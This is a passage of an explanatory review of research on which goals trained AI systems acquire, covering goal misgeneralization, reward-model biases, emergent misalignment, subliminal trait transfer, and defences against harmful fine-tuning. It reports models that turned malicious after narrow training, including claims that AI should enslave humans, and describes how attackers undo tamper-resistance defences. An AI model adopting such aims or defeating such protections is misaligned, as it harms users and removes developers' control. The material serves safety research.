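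A more basic limitation is that the theorems in this area describe only what the training signal reinforces, while a trained system can have goals from other sources. Goal misgeneralization can occur without any reward for planning ahead. In CoinRun, for example, approval of each step towards the coin would be equally consistent with the goal "go right". The causal diagrams also treat each step as a separate decision, but one network makes all the decisions, so an update for the second step may change what it does at the first.

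Long-term aims can also come from pretraining. A language model trained only to predict the next word can still write coherent paragraphs, so one-step training does not by itself produce one-step behaviour. If a model already has a long-term aim when reinforcement learning begins, one-step updates do not reward that aim, but they also do not remove it unless it leads to actions the overseer rates poorly. Farquhar and colleagues mention that a model with an established character might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

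A model's existing tendencies also determine what reinforcement learning can find. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies when language models abandon a familiar action after it fails. Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as expected from their training data. Rewards for good outcomes then moved them towards the best policy, so they switched more where it helped and less where it didn't. But when the researchers made switching rare in the training data, reinforcement learning did not discover it and made it rarer still. These experiments concern single actions, not goals. If the same holds for tampering, training data in which it hardly ever occurs could keep reinforcement learning from finding it, but equally rare useful behaviours would be just as hard to find.

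## Which goals trained systems have acquired in experiments

Experiments can partly establish how strongly a learner's bias favours one goal over another. Researchers can train a system on data that fit several goals, then test it in situations where those goals require different behaviour. If they change only one thing between runs, such as the random seed or the starting weights, they can also see whether it affects which goal the system acquires.

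### Wrong goals in simple games

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps ran past the coin, and *Goal Misgeneralization* replicated this behaviour. In the original study, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end collected more than that, but this need not mean that they had learned to pursue coins. *CoinRun* reports a surplus of 3.63% for its own standard agent and suggests that the agent may only have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

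*CoinRun* also describes an agent with a different learning algorithm that did go for the coin. But this agent kept learning, without reward information, on levels with the coin elsewhere, so its success doesn't show what the algorithm would have learned from the original levels alone.

In a maze, exceptions in the training data were less effective at correcting the wrong goal. The agent, a mouse, earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. Going to the corner no longer earned every reward, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

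A third game shows how an agent can come to value a means to its goal. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards.

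These agents had two parts that learned different things: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and it made no noticeable difference whether a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had always been. An actor seeking the highest estimates would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through. The actor's behavior fits the goal "go right" and the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", so it is a simplification to say that the agent acquired a single goal.

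An agent that misses the reward may have a wrong goal or no goal at all. The researchers tested a way to tell these apart on a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated how likely a path would be if the agent were heading for some square, averaged over all the squares it might be heading for, and how likely it would be if the agent followed an arbitrary rule that maps each situation to a move. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths that led reliably to the goal's old position, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random once the starting point had changed. The method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and its result depends on which goals the researcher assumes are possible.

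### The same training with a different seed

The same study trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to have learned the colour rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in this test. The agent sees a shrunken image of the maze, and the shrinking made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent often could not have chosen the line because it could not see it.

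Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without this flaw, which also cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement, so the researchers could tell a change of goal from a loss of skill.

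Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. All these agents had learned the training task from the same kind of levels, and their preferences differed only because of the random seed.

The way computers store colours explains this result. An image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow combines full red and full green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking in either the red or the green channel. In the green channel, a green line looks like the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on this channel will tend to choose the green line. In the red channel, the green line has no brightness but the yellow gem does, so an agent that relies on this channel will tend to choose the gem. The apparent preference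 for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice of channel.

Further tests supported this explanation without fully confirming it. On black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line, and their choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected these agents to agree, because only one channel carries any information in that setting. But the agents still split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

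They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Exactly one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Such outliers matter to anyone who wants to conclude from experiments that a training method does not produce some goal. Suppose a method produces a bad goal in one run out of 500. The probability that 100 runs all avoid it is

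0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

An experiment of that size would therefore probably miss the goal. It would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and nobody can train a frontier model that many times. AISI's list of open questions includes how much a model's behaviour in new situations depends on its random starting weights.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

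A training method can also search for the exceptions that reveal a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares standard training, which maximises the average score over a fixed distribution of levels, with minimax regret training. In minimax regret training, an adversary selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the agent is trained to minimise that shortfall.

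Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels where pursuing the wrong goal lowers the score. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. Real training stops somewhat short of the best average score, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the agent with the wrong goal scores well enough to be a possible result of training. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If the cheese is nearly always elsewhere after deployment, the same agent may lose almost all of the available score. This argument doesn't establish which of the agents permitted by standard training the learner's bias selects.

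An adversary that selects only the exceptional levels raises the agent's loss from 0.01 to as much as 1. In general, if the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore under any distribution of levels. This proof does not depend on what the wrong goal is, so nobody has to identify it in advance.

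The theorem comes close to excluding a class of bad behaviour, since it does not depend on the learner's bias. But it assumes that training gets within ε of the minimum, that the reward is correct even in rare levels, and that the adversary can produce every kind of level that matters. It also concerns only behaviour in those levels, so an agent that behaves well in all of them for some ulterior reason still satisfies it.

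Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small mazes: one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests game. They varied the share of levels that could reveal the wrong goal from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. With standard training, agents in the corner maze and the keys game pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that corrected the CoinRun agents is therefore not enough in every environment.

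Training based on regret usually needed far fewer revealing levels. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1% of levels were revealing. The best version could make small changes to difficult levels and had access to the highest achievable score in each level. It still worked well in all three mazes when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

Without that knowledge, the method has to estimate regret, and the estimate can be wrong. The estimator that needs less computation compares the agent's current score with its best earlier score in the same level. If the agent has only ever pursued the wrong goal in a level, its best earlier score also comes from pursuing that goal, so the estimated regret is close to zero and does not lead the adversary to select the level. In the keys game, where the agent rarely gets a high score by chance on the revealing levels, the more flexible adversary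 with this estimator did worse than standard training. If no training level is revealing, the adversary can help only if it can change levels into revealing ones.

### Two ways to read a reward from the same network

Reward models offer a cleaner test of inductive bias because researchers can keep the data and the starting network fixed and change only how the network produces its output. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares two designs. Both start with a language model and learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better.

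An explicit reward model takes the network's internal representation h of the prompt and response, which is a list of numbers, and computes a weighted sum u·h. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the response y after the prompt x:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from and β is a constant. A response thus has a high reward if training has made it more likely. Training adjusts either design so that the better response in each pair gets the higher reward.

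In a small experiment, the prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as better, and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same data, starting from four language models with three seeds each. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, so their ranking was nearly the reverse of the intended one.

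This happens because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. Making one phrase more likely makes others less likely, and the probability often falls most for phrases that could have appeared in the same place, which tend to have similar meanings. An explicit reward model has no such restriction. If it represents two responses similarly, raising the reward of one also raises the reward of the other.

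Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for responses of a single token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and for a network whose internal representations stay fixed. The model computes a score U_v·h for each token v, where U_v is a list of weights belonging to that token, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a better response a and a worse response b, the difference in log-probability is

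ln π(a|x) − ln π(b|x) = (U_a − U_b)·h

because the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels. Training therefore changes only the weights of tokens that appear in the data. Take two tokens that never appear there. Their rewards start out equal, since the model has not yet changed, and they remain equal however long training lasts. The implicit model's accuracy on such tokens is exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

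This proven inability to learn gives no protection against bad goals, because the model can learn neither the right ranking of those tokens nor the wrong one. The inability also disappears when the assumptions don't hold. In the experiment with paraphrases, where the whole network could change, the implicit models did not stay at 50%.

Larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three seeds. The average accuracies were

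| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New responses of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New responses of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another data set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
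| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did much better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. Implicit reward models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Neither design is closer to the intended reward in general, so a developer choosing between them would need to know what kind of change to expect.

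A competing explanation for the weakness of implicit models is that they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, and writing is often harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit models, but produced no correct routes. So a model can evidently learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them.

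### What a reward model keeps from its base model

The starting network is another source of bias. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built from two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Half of the 54 questions were about the worst thing instead of the greatest.

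Psychologists distinguish words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", from words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Reward models built from Llama ranked achievement words higher than those built from Gemma did, and ranked relationship words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as one would expect if it reflects values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. On average, five of a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring answers were about relationships and none were about achievement. For Llama models, an average of 3.67 were about relationships and 2.33 were about achievement.

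The developers of these models had used different data, so the researchers trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The difference was largest at the start and narrowed early in training, but in a run with 77,000 preference pairs it levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In other runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the difference, and about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. The results were similar whichever of two data sets the pairs came from.

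The gap between either family and a third, Qwen, remained even after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models by other researchers, one from each of the original families, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training objective included a term that preserves the network's ability to write text, and this term may also have preserved the network's values.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models by using the formula for an implicit reward in a new way. For any two language models, the formula gives the reward that would turn the first into the second. They weighted this reward so that words neither model would use did not dominate the result. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama favoured "Freedom" most and, apart from a formatting symbol, penalised "Love" most. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families,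 and the gap generally grew with model size. The same difference in word probabilities was present in versions that had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

The controlled runs show that the starting network can influence which reward function a learner infers from identical data. They don't show which feature of the starting network is responsible, since Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, vocabulary and pretraining data. One-word answers are also a narrow test. Finally, a model trained on these reward functions could acquire a goal that differs from both of them.

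During training, the Llama models came to rank words such as "families" higher, and the Gemma models did the same for words such as "choice", so these runs do not suggest that a base model makes some values impossible to learn. The inherited bias determined how much evidence was needed to change the ranking. Developers who collect too little preference data will partly get the values of their base model, which they probably chose for its performance.

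### From insecure code to general malice

A small amount of training data on one subject can change how a language model behaves on others. In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the existing model further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, which they called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching a security class, did not behave this way.

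The last comparison matters most here because the code was insecure in both cases. That code fits at least two descriptions of the assistant equally well: it writes insecure code, or it is generally willing to harm people. When the user requests the code as teaching material, writing it no longer implies malice, so the second description is no longer a good explanation.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later asked why training favours the general description. They produced the effect with other narrow data, such as bad medical advice, and in much smaller models. They could also make a model give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally, but only by penalising changes to its answers on other subjects. The network could therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training produced the general one instead.

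The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, meaning that it fit the training data better for a given size of change to the weights. It was also more stable, meaning that its performance suffered less when random noise was added to that change. Suppose that one unit of change towards "give harmful advice" improves the fit by 2, while one unit towards "give harmful medical advice only" improves it by 1. Gradient descent moves in each direction in proportion to the improvement, so it moves twice as far in the general direction. It therefore gets 2 × 2 = 4 units of improvement from that direction for every 1 × 1 = 1 from the other. When the fit is good enough and training stops, 80% of the improvement has come from becoming generally harmful.

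This is a kind of preference for simple solutions, but how simple a solution is depends on the model that fine-tuning starts from. Being "harmful in general" is a simple solution for a network that has already learned the concept from human writing, but it might not be for a network with random weights.

Attempts to get a different outcome by changing how training proceeds have so far had little success. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow data set to look for a narrower solution. None of the strong runs fit the training data as well while staying better aligned elsewhere, though a search over a few schedules doesn't rule out that another would work. They also found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests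 that much of the pattern is already present in the starting model, which agrees with what Christian and colleagues found for reward models.

Other results suggest caution about the size of the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the data. At first, a handful of good examples appeared to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this apparent reversal came from a difference in response length. After making the lengths similar, the researchers could repeatedly move the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the bad character could barely persist.

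Measurement adds to the uncertainty. A second language model usually judges whether an answer is misaligned, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the score for identical answers can shift substantially with a different judge or threshold. The usual score also does not distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, along with ability and coherence, and compares each harmful data set with a harmless one of the same form. The paper describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning adds very few new weights, but describes its cause as still contested.

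### Changing what the same answers teach

If the request in the training data can change what a model learns from insecure code, developers can choose the request to influence what the model learns. In late 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues, and separately Nevan Wichers and colleagues, proposed a method called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training data, and leaves it out when the model is in use.

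In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach both habits. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The same method, with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious, reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code.

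A likely explanation is that the instruction already makes the unwanted behaviour probable. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. If the model makes a single choice between two languages, the gradient that raises the score for Spanish is proportional to 1 minus the current probability of Spanish. That is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so the instruction reduces the pressure to change by a factor of about 20. What little the model does learn may also apply mainly when the instruction is present.

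The instruction leaves the training responses unchanged but adds a third explanation of the data, "speak Spanish when told to", which requires almost no change to the model. A developer can thus steer a model away from a goal that fits the data without removing any bad examples, but has to know which trait to name. The model can still show the trait when a user gives an instruction similar to the one in training.

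### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Unlike in the experiments above, a person who read the data could not have guessed what a model might learn from them. The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, removed anything other than numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

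Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why this can happen when teacher and student share their starting weights. Suppose that a small training step Δ gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the step changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student starts where the teacher started and takes a small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. With squared error, gradient descent moves it in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is

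Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. Whatever the input is, the student never moves away from the direction that gave the teacher its trait. If Δ was itself a gradient step towards the trait, the student moves towards the trait too, unless the overlap is exactly zero.

The inputs therefore need not relate to owls. In a test with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, a student learned only from random noise images and teacher outputs that did not stand for any digit. It still recognised more than half of real digits, provided it had the teacher's starting weights.

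The proof fails if the starting weights differ. The student then has a different matrix of derivatives, and part of the difference between the two outputs comes from where the networks started rather than from the trait, so the overlap can have either sign. The theorem also covers only one small step in which the student copies the teacher's outputs directly, whereas the language models were trained for many steps, only on numbers sampled from the teacher. The theorem therefore helps explain the owl result but does not guarantee it.

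Transfers between different language models mostly failed, as the theorem would suggest. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of a Qwen model. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could pass traits to each other, apparently because they share their starting weights. A developer could reduce this risk by never training a model on the output of a closely related one. But the Qwen model's failure to acquire a love of owls from those numbers is only weak evidence that it can't acquire one, since training on a few hundred sentences praising owls would probably be enough.

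## Making harmful objectives hard to fine-tune into a model

A few hundred sentences can change a language model's preferences because its existing weights make new behaviours easy to learn. Some functions, such as parities, are naturally hard for gradient descent to learn. A designer can also try to make a harmful objective hard to learn, by choosing starting weights or pretraining data that make later training towards it slow or unsuccessful. Most of this work concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune on any data they choose. The same methods might also help developers avoid instilling a bad goal by accident in their own later training.

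### Simulating the attacker during training

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, propose models that remain useful for their intended task but give an attacker no head start on a harmful one. They measure the head start as

max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θ_random, Dₙ))

where Dₙ is a set of n examples of the harmful task, M is performance on that task, and each maximum covers the training procedures f that the attacker can afford to try. The first term starts from the released weights θ and the second from random weights. An ideal self-destructing model has a head start of zero or less. A negative value adds no protection, since the attacker can always discard the weights and start afresh.

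The method uses two nested loops. The inner loop copies the model and trains the copy on the harmful task for K steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that this simulated training fails while the useful task still works:

θ ← θ − η·∇[ L_useful(θ) − (1/K)·Σ L_harmful(θₖ) ]

Here η is the step size and θₖ is the copy after k steps of harmful training. Because θₖ depends on θ, backpropagating through the simulated training shows how to change θ to make that training less successful. The outer loop also improves the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer, so the model has to withstand stronger attacks as training goes on.

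On a yes-or-no task, the outer loop could raise the harmful loss by making the model give exactly the wrong answers. An attacker could then make the model very good at the task by flipping the sign of its outputs. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker apply the best linear correction to the model's outputs before they measure the loss, which helped modestly in their tests.

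The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and short professional biographies. The useful task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful task was to infer their gender. Every pronoun was replaced with "they", because otherwise even an untrained network learned to infer gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. Each test attacker tried 50 training configurations, and starting from the protected weights gave almost no advantage over starting from random ones. Simulating 16 attack steps during training was enough to achieve this, although the test attackers took up to 1,000. An older method, equivalent to simulating no steps, had no apparent effect. The result covers one harmful task, which the designers had chosen in advance and had data for.

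### Conditions for immunity

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions for a successful defence, the first of which comes in two grades. Let f measure how harmful a model is, let g measure how useful it is, and let φ be the most harm the defender will accept. The ordinary model has weights θₜ after t steps of further training, and the immunised model has weights θ*ₜ. In slightly simplified form, the conditions are

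| Condition | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance | f(θ*ₜ, D_harm) ≤ φ for every t | No amount of harmful training succeeds |
| Weak resistance | f(θ*ₜ, D_harm) ≤ φ for every t < T | Harmful training needs at least T steps, more than the attacker can afford |
| Stability | g(θ*₀, D_ref) ≈ g(θ₀, D_ref) | The model is as useful as before |
| Generalisation | Resistance also holds for harmful data D′_harm that the defender did not use | The attacker may bring different examples |
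| Trainability | g(θ*ₜ₁, D_ok) ≈ g(θₜ₂, D_ok), where t₁ and t₂ differ by at most ε | Harmless skills take about as long to learn |

Trainability is optional, but without it people with harmless purposes would have a reason to undo the protection.

Strong resistance would mean that a model could not acquire the harmful objective however long it was trained. A defender can hardly achieve this for published weights through training alone, because someone with enough data and computing power can train a new network. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves such attackers out of its framework and suggests cryptographic locks on the weights as a way to achieve strong resistance. Weak resistance only requires the defender to make T large.

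### How conditioning sets the number of steps

Much of the later work tries to increase T through the curvature of the harmful loss. Suppose this loss depends on two weights:

L(w₁, w₂) = ½·(a·w₁² + b·w₂²), with a > b > 0.

The attacker wants to bring both weights to zero. A step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies w₁ by 1 − ηa and w₂ by 1 − ηb. If η exceeds 2/a, w₁ grows with every step, so the steep direction limits the step size. With η = 1/a, the first step brings w₁ to zero, but each step multiplies w₂ by

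1 − b/a = 1 − 1/κ

where κ = a/b is the condition number. Shrinking w₂ to a fraction ε of its initial value therefore takes

t = ln(1/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/κ)) ≈ κ·ln(1/ε)

steps. To reach 1%, gradient descent needs 44 steps if κ is 10, 459 if it is 100, and about 46,000 if it is 10,000. For a loss with many weights, a and b become the largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

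Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, define an immunised model in these terms. Its features must make κ much larger for the harmful task than the raw inputs do, without raising κ for the useful task or spoiling performance on it. They analyse a linear feature map θ, on top of which the attacker trains one more linear layer. With squared error, the Hessian is proportional to

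θᵀ·XᵀX·θ

where X contains the inputs of the attacker's task.

The labels do not appear in this formula. In this setting, conditioning can therefore make a kind of input hard to learn from, but it cannot make a reward function harder to learn than its negative, and neither can the choice of kernel.

Zheng and colleagues point out that θ cannot separate the harmful task from the useful one if the main directions of their input data line up. This is clearest when one task's XᵀX is a multiple of the other's, because κ is then always the same for both. If only the directions match, θ can sometimes still separate the tasks. Suppose the two features have strengths of 100 and 1 in the useful data, and 2 and 1 in the harmful data. Shrinking the first feature tenfold divides its strength by 100, so the useful task's κ falls from 100 to 1 and the harmful task's κ rises from 2 to 50.

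On house-price data, their method multiplied κ by about 19 for the task they had labelled harmful and cut it by about 95% for the useful task. The effect was smaller in deep networks, to which the theory doesn't strictly apply. With car recognition as the harmful task, κ rose by a factor of 2.4 in one image network, whose accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. In another, κ rose by a factor of 7.9 and accuracy on the original task improved by a percentage point. By the formula above, a factor of 2.4 means training takes about 2.4 times as many steps in the slowest direction, which would do little to stop a determined attacker.

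### Slow directions and flat starting points

A large κ does not guarantee slow training, because it describes only the slowest direction. If a is 100 and b is 0.01, κ is 10,000. When both weights start at 1, the first step sets w₁ to zero and removes 99.99% of the loss, so an attacker who can tolerate the remaining 0.01% can stop there. If training instead starts at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 100, the loss is again about 50, but the first step removes only 0.02% of it.

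Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, conclude that the harmful loss should also have a small gradient at the released weights. They call such a region a plateau. If the curvature is at least b in every direction, then

L − L_min ≤ |∇L|² / (2b)

so a starting point can combine a small gradient with a high loss only if b is very small. Their method, BECON, simulates one small harmful step of length ρ and penalises the resulting fall in harmful loss, which is approximately ρ·|∇L|. It also tries to increase κ, using a cheap estimate because the full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute.

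Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON on a model with 7 billion parameters, simulating a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. Of the customer's 1,000 training examples, a fifth were harmful and the rest taught mathematics. After fine-tuning, a model without BECON gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious requests. The condition-number term alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. In another test, where all the training data were harmful, the share of harmful answers rose from 1% after 5 passes through the data to 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe BECON as slowing harmful training rather than preventing it. Stability was also imperfect, since scores on two tests of general ability fell by around four points.

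### Why a change of coordinates matters

The condition number depends on the coordinates and the optimiser as well as the loss. If we write u = √a·w₁ and v = √b·w₂, the loss in the example becomes ½·(u² + v²), which has a condition number of 1, so gradient descent finishes in one step. Newton's method has the same effect in the original coordinates because it divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, reduces the number of steps from about κ to about √κ, or from 46,000 to a few hundred at κ = 10,000. These calculations are exact only for a quadratic loss, and in a large network an optimiser can at best approximate the curvature.

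A defender can instead use the same freedom to slow training, by choosing coordinates that leave the model's outputs unchanged. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) develop such a method, SpecDef, which greatly increases the largest curvature of the loss and so forces the attacker to take tiny steps. In their tests, strong settings made harmful training break down at every learning rate they tried, and three optimisers that account for curvature did not solve the problem for the attacker.

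However, they also prove that, under standard assumptions about the network, an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences, including their own. The work required grows only linearly with the size of the model. The quadratic example makes this less surprising, since a change of coordinates leaves everything the model has learned in place. Rosati and colleagues still think these methods are useful against accidental misuse, but that protecting against skilled attackers will require methods that do more than control the speed of convergence.

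### Leaving the knowledge out

One such method is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation, even when a second model reviewed flagged documents.

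O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Such tests can mislead, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with protections added after pretraining. Three hundred million tokens is a lot for fine-tuning, but only about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training.

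Filtering makes learning harder in a different way from conditioning, because it removes facts that a better optimiser cannot recover. An attacker's training data have to supply them. But the filtered models could still use such facts when the prompt contained them. Adding documents with false information to the training data did not help, and often raised the models' test scores.

Independent tests have been less encouraging. Rosati and colleagues retested ten earlier defences, including data filtering, and ordinary further training eventually overcame all of them, though filtering generally held out longest. The work so far therefore offers weak resistance, meaning that more training is needed to learn a harmful objective, which hinders someone who can do only a limited amount.

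### Confining a skill to one part of the network

A filter protects only against material that it recognises. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, propose a method that depends less on complete labels. Ordinary training works backwards through the network to find how much each unit v contributed to the error. Gradient routing multiplies each step of this calculation by a factor α that the designer chooses separately for each training example:

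routed gradient at v = Σ α(v, u)·(routed gradient at u)·∂u/∂v

where the sum covers the units u that receive input from v. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks that path. For instance, if an example would change two weights by 2 and 3, and the designer blocks the path to the first, only the second changes. The designer can thus direct what the model learns from labelled examples into particular units and later delete those units.

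Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The aim was to make it forget stories containing words such as "forest" and "tree", which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra units to the model and sent the updates from selected words in these stories to those units. After training, they deleted the units and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the model's ability to predict such stories more thoroughly than filtering out the labelled ones did. The method also worked on a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

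The advantage over filtering seems to come from an effect called absorption, in which the chosen units also take on related material that nobody labelled. In another model, the researchers directed only the updates for the word "California" to a single number in the network's internal state. That number also came to represent words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

A third experiment applied gradient routing to goal-like behaviour. An agent in a small grid world learned by reinforcement to go to two kinds of squares, called diamonds and ghosts. Gradient routing placed the two behaviours in separate modules, and switching off the ghost module steered the agent towards diamonds. This worked even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

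### Missing knowledge and missing goals

A model without dangerous knowledge can still acquire a harmful aim. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it express malice, although the code taught it no biology. Filtering biology out of the training data also leaves the idea of harming people in the rest of the data. A filtered model with a harmful aim might lack the means to carry it out, but it could use relevant facts if it found them. A model can also know a great deal about viruses and use that knowledge only to help design vaccines.

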